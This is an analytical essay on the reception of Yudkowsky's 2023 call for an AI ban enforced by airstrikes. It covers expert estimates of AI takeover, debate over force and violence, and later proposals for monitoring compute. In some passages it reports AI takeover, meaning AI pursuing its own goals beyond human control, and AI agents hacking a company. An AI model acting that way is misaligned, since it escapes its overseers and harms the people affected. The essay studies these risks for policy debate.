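These figures are weak evidence. Only 15 per cent of the people invited took part, and AI researchers are not known to be good at forecasting. Wording can also change the answers, as in a related study where college graduates' estimates of the risk differed almost a millionfold depending on how they were asked.

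More recent surveys don't settle much. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety. In the 2023 survey, people who had thought more about the risks tended to give higher estimates. Learning about the subject may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to read about it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean estimate of about 50 per cent among the audience before a Harvard event, but the audience had chosen to come, and the question differed slightly from the 2023 one. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes asking AI models the 2023 question, but their answers probably reflect what people have already written.

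Well-known individuals disagree even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Yudkowsky's estimate of the probability of doom as above 95 per cent, Bengio's as 20 per cent, and that of Yann LeCun, another pioneer of modern AI, as below 0.01 per cent. Not everyone means the same thing by doom. Amodei's 10 to 25 per cent, for example, is the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", as quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

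In late 2026 some people in the industry sounded more alarmed. Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* reports that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic over fears of runaway AI, and that a colleague who stayed agreed with him. Security experts responded that the incidents so far called for tighter oversight rather than panic.

In November, just after joining the board of the OpenAI Foundation, Paul Christiano warned of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback, put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, thinks that superintelligence is closer than expected and that nobody knows how to keep it under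 control.

About a week later, Christiano told Patel (2026) in the interview *Paul Christiano* that the risk of an AI takeover in the next year was closer to 10 per cent than to 1. He thought it would be significantly higher if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano was speaking as a private citizen.

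Christiano's figures are for an AI takeover rather than extinction, so they need adjusting before they can be used in the formula. He uses "takeover" to mean a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no longer stop them. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but he does not say that everyone would. If a takeover killed half of humanity on average, a 50 per cent chance of takeover would count as a 25 per cent risk of extinction.

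Governments would also need a long time to negotiate Yudkowsky's agreement, so it could not prevent a takeover next year. Christiano's immediate proposal is much milder than airstrikes: AI companies would stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, which he thinks might take six to twelve months. If a pause like this could remove much of the risk, a government should count only the further reduction that the threat of force would bring.

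Other people think the danger from AI is remote. In *Will AI kill us all*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) says it is irresponsible to predict that AI will soon kill everyone. He accepts that AI has achieved impressive results in mathematics, but argues that AI systems have so far improved only parts of themselves, under human direction. Nobody has shown that an AI system can keep improving itself without help. This is a reason to doubt sudden, runaway self-improvement, but companies could still build a dangerous system with people directing the work.

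### Acting on an extreme estimate

Yudkowsky's estimate of the risk from AI is much higher than most researchers'. One reader of the essay argued that people who know they are outliers should be cautious about extreme action, even if they remain confident after considering the disagreement. Otherwise, the most alarmed people will act even when most experts think the action is harmful.

The same reader pointed out that Yudkowsky was only making a recommendation to governments, which would also hear from more typical experts. A government would not have to share his certainty, either. The mean answers to the survey's direct questions are all above 10 per cent, though the questions also cover outcomes short of extinction. But the government would need to believe that the threat would work, and AI researchers know no more about that than anyone else.

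Another reader saw the essay as using a quick calculation of expected value to justify something that sounds crazy, a kind of reasoning this reader thought people should have learned to reject. The critic of ultimatums made a similar point, citing the fraud at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Its founder was a prominent supporter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. After the fraud came to light, many in the movement stressed that good aims do not excuse unethical acts.

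One practical reason for this distrust is that nobody can tell in advance how much the threat would reduce the risk from AI. If it removed a tenth of a 10 per cent risk instead of half, the acceptable increase in nuclear risk would fall from 5.9 per cent to 1.2 per cent. People who already favor a policy may choose the estimate that supports it, and nobody can undo a nuclear war.

Supporters can answer that governments already make such trades. Under nuclear deterrence, they threaten a war that could kill hundreds of millions of people to prevent an attack. Yudkowsky also wanted governments to adopt the policy openly, which would let others check the reasoning. And a government that refuses to make the threat accepts whatever risk from AI remains. These are good answers to someone who objects to any such calculation. But the coalition would threaten a country that had attacked nobody, whereas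 deterrence is usually aimed at a country that attacks first.

### The benefits a ban would forgo

A ban could lead to deaths even if nobody dropped a bomb, by delaying medical advances. About 60 million people, or 0.75 per cent of humanity, die each year, and some people hope that advanced AI will cure most diseases and stop aging. One forum commenter estimated that, if AI could do this, a thirty-year ban would lead to between 1.9 and 3.8 billion deaths.

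That assumes AI would succeed almost at once. Suppose the chance of this is only one in ten, and that the threat is what makes a thirty-year ban hold. The expected cost is then:

0.1 × 30 × 0.75% = 2.25%

A threat that halved a 10 per cent risk of extinction would still save lives on balance, but the acceptable increase in the risk of nuclear war would fall from 5.9 per cent to 3.2 per cent.

Supporters of a ban reply that it would only delay these benefits, while extinction would end them for good. They add that ordinary medical research would continue. This reply is strong for anyone who cares equally about future generations, but it offers little to a person who is seventy or seriously ill. Someone who cares only about people alive today has more reason to accept the risk from AI.

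### A small country's medical AI

The same critic's example, in which Uganda is bombed for trying to train an AI to cure a disease, raises a problem that better estimates would not solve. Uganda has no nuclear weapons, so attacking it would add almost nothing to the risk of nuclear war. If the strike killed 50 people, the formula would justify it as long as it cut the risk of extinction by more than 50 in 8 billion, or about six in a billion. If another 500,000 people died for lack of the cure, the required reduction would still be only about six in 100,000.

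A coalition could claim that much for almost any large cluster. A nuclear power can protect itself by threatening to retaliate, which raises q, so the formula gives the least protection to the countries least able to defend themselves.

A supporter might reply that force is justified against someone who unintentionally endangers others, if nothing milder will work. On that view, the coalition would have to try milder options first, such as training the medical model for Uganda in a monitored data center or paying for other research on the disease. Yudkowsky's possible exception for AI trained only on biology might also cover the project, though he was ready to drop the exception.

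The critic did not think compensation would make the bombing right. But if Uganda turned down a serious offer of help and refused inspections, the coalition would have a better case. The coalition could also warn the staff to leave before the strike, which would save most of them but would not help the patients.

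## The backlash over the airstrike sentence

The essay came up at the White House press briefing on 30 March 2023, the day after TIME published it. Peter Doocy of Fox News first asked whether the government would regulate AI, as the signatories of the pause letter wanted. Karine Jean-Pierre, President Biden's press secretary, pointed to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles the administration had published the previous October, and said a "comprehensive process" was under way.

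Doocy then turned to Yudkowsky without naming him. According to the official White House transcript, he said an expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was predicting that "literally everyone on Earth will die" without an indefinite pause, and asked whether Jean-Pierre agreed that this did not sound good. The room laughed, and so did Jean-Pierre, who remarked on his delivery. "It sounds crazy. But is it?" Doocy asked, and she mentioned the comprehensive process again. When he asked whether Biden worried that AI could become self-aware, she said the administration was taking the subject very seriously and thanked him for the drama. The next reporter apologized for turning to "a little more serious topic", Russia's detention of an American journalist.

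Nobody in the exchange mentioned GPUs, a treaty or airstrikes. Doocy quoted Yudkowsky's prediction but left out nearly all of his proposal, so Jean-Pierre never had to give the government's view of it.

Some of Yudkowsky's supporters were still delighted. One wrote on the forum LessWrong that until that week, nobody who could claim to be a world leader had known about the debate. Another reader pointed out that Barack Obama had discussed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* with a magazine in 2016, and that his administration had cited MIRI's papers in a report on AI the same year.

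### From "airstrike" to "nuclear strike"

The press paid much more attention to the airstrikes. Data Center Dynamics put the sentence in its headline and wrote that Yudkowsky wanted people to be prepared to "blow up" rogue facilities, but the article was mostly a neutral summary and quoted the demands at length. Futurism described him as wanting to end AI "militantly" and "by any means necessary", which are not his words, but concluded that he might be worth listening to. AI Magazine's *Rogue data centres may need to be destroyed* began, "We may have to bomb rogue data centres to save humanity." The technology publication Every came closest to his meaning when it described a multinational shutdown and the "lawful destruction" of rogue data centers.

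Data Center Dynamics and Futurism both left out what Yudkowsky had written about nuclear war. Vice quoted his words in full but misread them. It claimed that he wanted to threaten countries with nuclear weapons and, a few paragraphs after the quotation, that he thought the great powers "should not stop short of a full nuclear exchange" to prevent advanced AI. It also mistook his ceiling on computing power for a limit on electricity.

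The airstrike and the risk of a nuclear exchange appear only a few lines apart in the essay, and a reader who conflates them would think it proposes a nuclear strike on a data center. TIME may have encouraged the confusion by illustrating the essay with a mushroom cloud made of circuits.

Vice's main objection, which does not depend on the error, was that a war would follow if the United States or China bombed a data center in the other country, even with conventional weapons. The Pentagon had recently shot down a Chinese balloon, and Vice could not imagine it responding mildly to an airstrike on San Antonio. Yudkowsky did not propose such a strike, because he wanted both countries in the agreement. But Vice thought it absurd to expect one nuclear superpower to talk another out of AI research, and if the two never agree, an attack by one on the other is a real possibility. Vice also thought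 the essay distracted from harm that AI was already doing, such as facial recognition leading police to jail innocent Black people.

Mike Solana, who runs the technology newsletter Pirate Wires, wrote the angriest of these responses, *Bomb the Data Centers (Smart People Agree)*. He summarized one demand as "airstrike any country that attempts to build new GPU clusters", which changed the target from a data center to a country and left out the agreement that the strike was supposed to enforce. But he also quoted the sentence about nuclear exchange word for word, and accused Yudkowsky of trying to obscure it afterwards on Twitter and on a podcast. He argued that the violence Yudkowsky had just proposed was the only violence that wasn't speculative, though he saw real dangers in AI and wanted AI companies to be more open about their work.

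Solana compared Yudkowsky to the physicist Edward Teller, who suggested in 1942 that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Work on the bomb continued, and the atmosphere did not ignite. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because physicists calculated before the first test that it wouldn't, and Yudkowsky complains that nobody can do a similar calculation for superintelligence.

People on Twitter pressed Yudkowsky with hypothetical questions about how far he would go, and he felt obliged to answer. One answer was the tweet, later deleted, about how many people could be allowed to die to prevent AGI. A blogger who shared many of his fears thought at least two of his answers were wrong and unwise to give. The economist Tyler Cowen took Yudkowsky's openness as a sign that he was not so intelligent.

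Yudkowsky was still objecting to the misquotations three years later. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), he recalled that TIME had given him one day to write the piece and that he thought he had worded the sentence carefully. He accused some opponents of inventing quotes in which he called for "bombing" or "nuking" data centers. He is right about "nuking", but his complaint about "bombing" is harder to accept, since destroying a building by airstrike is bombing it. However, "bombing data centers" omits the word "rogue", and with it the idea that most countries would already have banned such data centers.

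### Whether it was a call for violence

The longest argument was over whether Yudkowsky had called for violence. He had tried to head off this charge before the essay appeared, tweeting on 10 February 2023 that alignment researchers never advocated violence and that their opponents were claiming otherwise for political gain. When people objected, he explained that by "violence" he meant individuals starting to use force. He said he still wanted police to exist and would support even military action to shut down laboratories that were making germs more dangerous.

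After the essay, Yudkowsky defended himself by citing two novelists, George Orwell and Robert Heinlein, who had taught him to admit that politics rests on force. People who break a law go to prison, and guards may shoot them if they try to escape. Enforcing a treaty may require a war, or sanctions that starve families. Yudkowsky thought an honest writer should state that harm openly, so that critics could argue that it was too great. He also accepted that the legality of force does not determine whether it is right.

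He explained the distinction more fully in 2026. He argued that in a well-run state, force comes from a short list of sources with rules that anyone can learn, so people can avoid it. They know, for example, that they can pay their taxes and not get shot. He argued that most people use the word "violence" for force that they can neither predict nor avoid. He said the force behind an AI ban should be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided".

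This fits a ban inside a country well, but it is less convincing when a coalition bombs a country that never agreed to the ban. One LessWrong reader compared such a threat to "Your money or your life." A robber's threat is also predictable, and the victim can avoid violence by handing over the money. A tax collector differs from a robber in having the authority to collect, and a coalition has no accepted authority over a country that has not consented unless the UN Security Council grants it. Another reader pointed out that people who urged the invasion of Iraq in 2003 were plainly calling for violence, even though they described it as self-defense. By that standard, Yudkowsky was proposing a preventive war.

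His defenders replied that treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons also depend on force, and nobody describes their supporters as calling for violence. They argued that clear rules backed by a clear threat make fighting less likely. One defender thought that a missile strike on a single site known to be developing a weapon of mass destruction should not count as a war. Critics answered that countries have rarely used force over arms treaties. One reader knew of no treaty that authorized force against an outside country that had attacked nobody. He thought Israel had been right to bomb Osirak but did not accept the raid as a precedent, because no treaty had authorized it.

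Some readers also asked whether the rule would apply to every country. A Russian reader disliked Yudkowsky's use of Russia as the country to bomb and planned to write "another country's" data center when translating the passage. He asked whether Yudkowsky's supporters would bomb an American data center if the United States refused to join. At least two, one of them American, said they would support it. A rule that applied to the United States too would look more like law, but it would still lack the consent of the country being attacked.

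One critic, tired of arguing about the word "violence", wrote that everyone agreed Yudkowsky wanted states to cooperate in destroying large GPU clusters, even if this killed people and risked a nuclear war, because he thought the alternative was worse. That summary is fair, and it makes the label less important. Any proposal to use military force is literally "a call for violence", but people usually take the phrase to mean that someone should hurt somebody now, which Yudkowsky did not propose. His supporters worried that if the phrase covered both, they could no longer condemn individual attacks without seeming to contradict themselves.

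Solana thought people who predicted the end of the world and then went on podcasts were contradicting themselves. He compared them to opponents of abortion who called it murder but did nothing drastic to stop it, whom he had never quite believed. He did not expect Yudkowsky to attack anyone, but he thought someone less stable might take the prediction seriously. He ended, "You're going to get someone killed."

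### Disagreement among people who feared AI

Many people who shared Yudkowsky's fears admired the essay. They had spent years discussing extinction among themselves while telling outsiders something milder, and some felt that the public had been misled. One reader liked that the essay openly asked for a great deal. Roon, a pseudonymous writer well known in the AI industry, appreciated its honesty and looked down on people who predicted doom but would not say what followed from it.

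Others feared that Yudkowsky had damaged their cause. A reader with contacts at a leading AI laboratory reported that the prevailing view there was that he had come across as an "unhinged lunatic". This is plausible, but it comes from one anonymous person at an unnamed company. Another reader wrote that if one of the major companies saw him this way, he might have ruined humanity's future, because alignment could succeed only if researchers at those companies took it seriously. A third expected other alignment teams to find their work harder.

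There was less evidence about governments, but the sentence did not make Yudkowsky unwelcome everywhere. By his own account in 2026, people planning a national ban on new data centers asked for his opinion. He told them that a data center in another country would be just as dangerous, and they later added a limit on GPU exports, though he was unsure how much his advice had mattered.

Much of the argument was about whether Yudkowsky should have mentioned airstrikes. One reader thought he could have written "make it illegal" without saying how the ban would be enforced. The blogger who disliked his answers on Twitter would have asked for the same treaty but left out the two widely quoted sentences. Others replied that critics would then have dismissed the ban as unenforceable. Yudkowsky gave the same reason in 2026 and added that an unenforced treaty would not stop anyone.

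A different complaint was that the essay hardly explained why a superintelligence would want to kill people. Readers new to the subject therefore had to judge a drastic remedy without hearing most of the case for it. One commenter said it was hard to blame them for being unconvinced. Another objected that Yudkowsky presented his family's fears for their daughter as typical of what insiders talked about, when his views were extreme even among researchers who worried about AI.

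Supporters had some evidence that the public was more receptive than technology workers. One said that a friend with no technical background had sent her the essay unprompted. Another mentioned AI to a stranger who rarely followed the news, and the stranger immediately predicted that robots would take over. Both stories come from people who wanted the essay to succeed, and neither shows what the friend or the stranger thought about bombing a data center. A poll from around that time found that 46 per cent of Americans, and 60 per cent of those under 30, were at least somewhat concerned that AI could end human life. That suggests the warning had an audience, but people can be concerned about AI without being willing to risk nuclear war to stop it.

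### The book and the return of the accusation

The airstrike proposal came up again when Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn* listed "authorizing military strikes on rogue data centers" among the demands that had made Yudkowsky one of the most controversial figures in the AI debate. This was more accurate than much of the 2023 coverage because it kept the word "rogue" and did not mention nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky had not softened his aim, and told the New York Times that he would call the book a success only if it helped bring about an effective treaty to shut AI down.

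The Soufan Center (2025), a research organization that studies security threats, warned in November that several trends might lead individuals to attack AI companies. These included young people's hostility to corporations, the politics of some AI companies and their leaders, and local anger about data centers.

The same month, OpenAI told employees at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place. Callers had told police that a co-founder of the protest group Stop AI was threatening to go to the company's offices and murder people. Goldman (2026) reports in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that the co-founder had disappeared after allegedly assaulting another Stop AI leader in a dispute, during which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. Stop AI says it removed him in 2025.

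On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. It started a small fire at the gate but hurt nobody. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters soon afterwards. He had allegedly hit the glass doors with a chair and told guards he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder and other crimes. *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) reports that he was carrying a document that discussed "our impending extinction" and threatened Altman.

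The Guardian's *How a Fiery Attack on Sam Altman's Home Unfolded* (2026) reports that Moreno-Gama said in a January podcast interview that he had become interested in Yudkowsky's arguments and then increasingly fixated on the danger from AI. This is good evidence that the prediction of extinction influenced him, but it doesn't show that the airstrike sentence did. Neither the Guardian nor the other two reports link him to that sentence. His parents said he was going through a mental health crisis. His public defender said he had a history of autism and mental illness and called the case "a property crime, at best". Moreno-Gama had not entered a plea by 18 April.

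Other incidents that month had less to do with extinction. Days before the fire, someone shot at the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis council member who had backed a data center in his district. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Gibson found a note under his doormat reading "No data centers", though police gave no motive. Two days after the fire, police arrested two people for allegedly firing shots from a car outside Altman's home, but released them without charge while the investigation continued.

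### Condemnations, denials and blame

Groups that campaign against advanced AI condemned the attack on Altman's home at once. Anthony Aguirre called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026). PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the most advanced AI, said that Moreno-Gama had posted 34 messages on its public forum in two years but had no role in the group. One message, which The Decoder also quoted, read, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." A moderator had given him a warning. Stop AI told Common Dreams that it did not condone "any violence whatsoever" and knew of no link to anyone associated with the group. It later found that he had also joined its forum, asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when told it would.

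Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, blamed the predictions themselves. She told Goldman that when Yudkowsky and others keep insisting extinction is imminent, nobody should be surprised if a follower goes to extremes, even without being told to. Some critics call such rhetoric stochastic terrorism, meaning speech that makes an attack by someone more likely without ordering one.

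If so, the heads of the AI companies share the blame. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* reports that Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In 2023, he and the chief executives of Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. After the attack, Altman wrote that fear of AI was justified but that people should "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics".

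Yudkowsky published *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* three days after the attack. He condemned it and wrote that he wanted Altman to live with nothing to fear except the law. He also answered the charge that anyone who believed his prediction ought to turn to violence, as Solana had suggested in 2023. He argued that attacks by individuals would not prevent extinction, because other companies would buy the chips and other researchers would make the discoveries. Stopping 5 per cent of AI research, he wrote, would only slightly delay everyone's death. He compared such attacks to a desperate parent killing a hundred puppies, which would not cure a child's cancer.

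One reader thought the comparison missed how an attacker reasons. Puppies have nothing to do with cancer, but Altman does influence AI, so someone might believe that attacking him would buy time. When asked on the podcast in January whether killing Altman would be wise, Moreno-Gama said no, because it was "not practical" and "not worth it". He may have been hiding his intentions, but if he meant it and the charges are true, a practical argument much like Yudkowsky's held him back for less than three months.

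Accused of stochastic terrorism, Yudkowsky replied that leaders should ask their followers to behave, but cannot succeed every time in a population where some people are mentally ill. He argued that society could not discuss any serious danger if nobody could describe one for fear of how one disturbed person might react. He also accused some accelerationists, people who want AI to advance faster, of taunting his side to become violent because violence would help the accelerationists' cause, though he said they did not represent the rest.

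Mauro Lubrano of the University of Bath, who studies anti-technology extremism, warned against confusing peaceful campaigners with people who want to destroy technology. He told Goldman that the Luddites, English textile workers of the early nineteenth century, turned to violence after others ignored their complaints about the new machines. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, similarly argued that peaceful protest gives people "something other than violence to do". Moreno-Gama's case fits Sizemore's view about as well as it fits Weiss-Blatt's. He spent time in two communities that talked about extinction, and both told him violence was unacceptable.

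## What later monitoring and treaty proposals kept, softened or dropped

Some of Yudkowsky's supporters hoped that his essay would make milder limits on AI easier to propose by shifting the Overton window, the range of policies that people can suggest without seeming extreme. Over the next three years, researchers, campaigners and even AI companies called for tracking chips, limiting training runs and creating an international inspectorate. But several of these ideas were older than the essay, and other events explain their spread at least as well.

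### What others had already proposed

In October 2022, nearly six months before the essay, the United States restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China. The restrictions showed that a government could identify such chips by their performance and control who bought them. ChatGPT appeared the following month, and politicians who had paid little attention to AI were soon holding hearings about it.

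On 20 March 2023, nine days before the essay and so independently of it, Yonadav Shavit of Harvard University published a scheme for verifying rules on large training runs. Each AI chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was working on. Developers would keep training records, which inspectors would use to check that the snapshots came from a permitted run. Governments would also track new chips from the factory so that nobody could secretly stockpile them. The scheme is far more detailed than the essay's "track all GPUs sold", and it exempts consumer devices.

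In May 2023 Sam Altman told the US Senate that the government should license the most capable models. A few days later, he and two other leaders of OpenAI wrote that superintelligence would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. The new body would inspect any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. In June António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, welcomed the idea of an AI agency modelled on the IAEA. OpenAI had raised the possibility of limiting the growth of computing power before Yudkowsky wrote for TIME, so the timing alone doesn't show that he influenced these proposals.

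In the TIME essay, Yudkowsky added demands for an indefinite ban, the closure of existing clusters and a willingness to use force. If he changed what others could ask for, their proposals should have included these demands.

### Where the influence can be traced

Later proposals mostly cite sources other than Yudkowsky's 2023 call. The best-known academic work on the subject, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry and colleagues, cites the Future of Life Institute, which organized the pause letter, when it mentions the argument for slowing or pausing AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by Barnett and Scher of MIRI, Yudkowsky's own institute, relies on Sastry's paper to explain why governments can control AI through chips, citing reasons such as how few companies make them.

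MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, opens by citing the book that Yudkowsky and Soares published in 2025. It also cites a 2022 essay by Yudkowsky on why alignment is hard. Its reference list doesn't include the TIME essay.

A missing citation is weak evidence that the essay had no influence, though. Academics seldom cite magazine articles, and a researcher who found it useful might still avoid naming someone whom officials associated with bombing.

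The draft's institutional link to Yudkowsky is much clearer. He co-founded MIRI, and Soares, its president, commented on the draft. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, with an international halt as its main policy goal. The draft would probably not exist without Yudkowsky, but he could have influenced his colleagues in many ways other than through his TIME article.

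Outside MIRI, it is harder to tell whether a proposal resembles the essay because of its influence. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, describes a "Compute Pause Button" that governments could use to stop training runs above agreed thresholds. Joep Meindertsma, who founded the campaign group PauseAI in 2023, co-wrote it. The paper models the system on nuclear and chemical arms control, financial regulation and emergency mobilization. The plan could have come from the essay, the pause letter, Shavit's scheme or the history of arms control.

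The Future of Life Institute moved closer to Yudkowsky's position. In 2023 it asked for a pause of at least six months. In late 2025 it organized a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. The statement drew tens of thousands of signatures, according to the conference version of MIRI's draft. Like Yudkowsky's moratorium, this prohibition has no fixed end. But AI had improved a great deal in those two years, which may be reason enough for the stronger demand.

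The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* describes how, after the pause letter and the warnings of 2023, people started using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties and stopped talking about the end of the world. This suggests that the essay did not permanently change the debate.

Calls to slow or pause AI returned in 2026, for reasons largely unrelated to the essay. Ferguson (2026), in *AIpocalypse Now*, complained that nearly everyone had agreed to slow AI down almost overnight, after a former Anthropic employee warned about extinction on television. He quoted Dario Amodei, who wanted independent evaluators inside AI companies, common safety standards in democratic countries and coordination with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible." In November, Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*,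 argued for an aggressive slowdown or a pause within six to twelve months. His main evidence was a report by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, on how far AI had sped up research at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Paul Christiano called that month for a pause until alignment and security were much better.

Jurkovic would start with the AI companies and California. AI agents from OpenAI had hacked another company that summer, and Jurkovic would turn to the federal government after an incident about ten times worse. Yudkowsky had appealed to national governments, but Jurkovic thinks there is too little time to wait for them, let alone for a treaty.

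The essay seems to have had a strong influence within MIRI and at most a modest one on wider interest in monitoring computing power. It may also have made other people less embarrassed to say what they already thought, but that effect would not appear in citations.

### Does an extreme demand help moderate ones?

Sociologists call the most extreme part of a movement its radical flank. It might help moderates by making them look reasonable by comparison, or harm them by making the whole movement look unreasonable. The sociologist Herbert Haines found some evidence of the helpful effect in the American civil rights movement, where moderate groups received more money from outside donors as other groups became more radical in the 1960s. But many other things changed in those years, and they may also have contributed to the increase.

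In 2022 Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg ran two online experiments, one on animal rights and the other on climate change, to test how a radical group affects support for moderates in the same movement. The 2,772 participants read about a moderate group, which was always described the same way, and a second group. The researchers varied whether the second group had radical aims and whether it used radical tactics, such as destroying property. Participants supported the moderates more when the second group used radical tactics, because the moderates then seemed less extreme. The second group's aims did not account for the effect.

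A British survey found something similar after a real protest. Researchers questioned 1,415 adults before and after the group Just Stop Oil disrupted traffic on London's orbital motorway in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group. Overall support for Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent. The change was small, and without a comparison group the researchers could not be sure the protest caused it.

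Extreme protest can still harm the group that uses it. In six earlier experiments by Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff, people supported a movement less when its members blocked highways or vandalized property. Both these results and the later ones can be true, since a radical group can lose support while moderate groups in the same movement gain some.

Going by Simpson's results, the essay should not have helped more moderate groups much, because Yudkowsky's aims were radical but his only tactic was to write an article. Someone who misread the essay as a call for individuals to attack data centers might have seen a radical tactic in it, but that misreading could also have led to real attacks.

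The participants also read about two clearly separate groups, whereas newspaper readers often hear about "doomers" in general, so Yudkowsky's reputation can more easily affect how they see others. The researchers measured public support, but decisions about AI chips depend largely on a few officials and companies.

An older experiment on bargaining may be a closer match, since it tested a large request followed by a smaller one. In 1975 Robert Cialdini and colleagues asked students to work unpaid with young offenders for two hours a week over two years. After the students refused, the researchers asked them to take some young offenders to the zoo for two hours. Half agreed, compared with 17 per cent of students who had heard only the smaller request.

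In a second experiment, a different person made the smaller request, and only about 10 per cent of students agreed, compared with 32 per cent of those who heard the smaller request alone. With about 20 students in each group, the drop could be chance, but there was no sign that hearing the large request first helped. Cialdini argued that people feel they should make a concession to someone who has just made one to them. Yudkowsky made no such concession, because the smaller demands came from other people.

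The evidence about AI itself is mostly anecdotal. For example, researchers at one laboratory reportedly thought Yudkowsky had come across as a lunatic. The experiments give no good reason to think the essay helped the more moderate proposals, but they don't show that it hurt them.

### The proposals compared

*A Narrow Path*, which the campaign group ControlAI published in October 2024, comes closer to Yudkowsky's position than OpenAI's or Sastry's proposals do. It would forbid superintelligence for 20 years while countries set up institutions to control it. A fixed term gives governments a date to plan around, but Yudkowsky would object that nobody knows whether 20 years is enough.

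Sastry and colleagues mainly describe what governments could do with control over computing power and treat a pause as one option among many. They write that it might be right to slow down, pause or even destroy software if its developers could not protect it from theft by terrorists or hostile states. They also consider limiting the total supply of computing power, which would give safety research time to catch up, but warn that a crude quota would have several drawbacks.

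The table compares these proposals with the TIME essay and MIRI's draft.

| Proposal | Length of ban | Ceiling on training | Chips tracked | States outside the agreement | Use of force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIME essay, March 2023 | Indefinite | Falls over time, no figure | All GPUs sold | The ban applies to them too | Airstrikes on rogue data centers |
| OpenAI's IAEA-style body, May 2023 | No ban | Inspections above a threshold | Computing power and energy use | Left open | None |
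| Sastry and colleagues, February 2024 | No ban, pause discussed | Discussed as an option | AI chips | Export controls | None |
| *A Narrow Path*, October 2024 | 20 years | Several tiers | Large concentrations of computing power | Incentives to join | Not part of the plan |
| MIRI's draft, November 2025 | Unlimited, until superintelligence is safe | 10²⁴ FLOP, monitoring above 10²² | New AI chips and all clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | No chips or chipmaking equipment, possible sanctions | Last resort, against members too |

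The later proposals all aim to control AI through computing power. None requires governments to track every GPU, and most do not call for the use of force.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes further variants. One is a worldwide halt to AI chip production, in case the hardware needed for dangerous AI does not exist yet. Another is Anthony Aguirre's plan to build limits on training into the chips themselves. A third is waiting until an emergency forces governments to stop AI development, then setting up monitoring. Its proposals would exempt home computers if possible, but not if dangerous models had already spread or training had become very cheap.

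Some American strategists want to be able to monitor computing power without committing the country to a ban. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarizes a strategy from RAND, a US research institute, that would keep as many options open as possible. The government would learn more about computing power at home and abroad and develop technology to verify a possible agreement. This would help prepare for a treaty like MIRI's, but RAND's stated aims include securing an advantage for the United States. Yudkowsky wanted the first country that stopped large training runs to renounce any such advantage.

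### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and Abeyta of MIRI published their draft agreement in November 2025, filling in many of the details that Yudkowsky left out. They argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is unacceptable, so a government could support the agreement without sharing his near-certainty. They also admit that it would mean giving up some benefits of AI and the United States' technological lead, and would create some risk of authoritarian abuse. They do not expect governments to adopt it soon.

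Under the draft, states would ban all training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers would have to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in advance, with their code and data. Inspectors from the United States and China would have to be present and approve each of these runs in writing, and developers could use only methods on an approved list. Runs below 10²² FLOP would need no permission.

Governments could not easily recall models that people had already downloaded. By mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10²⁴ FLOP in training, and many were freely available. The draft therefore sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on the further training of existing models, which would let people adapt them but not greatly improve them.

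Anyone could keep up to 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth in 2025) without monitoring. Larger clusters would have to be in declared facilities open to inspectors. An earlier talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, August 2025), put the limit at eight H100-equivalents, which is also about the number Yudkowsky and Soares suggest in their book.

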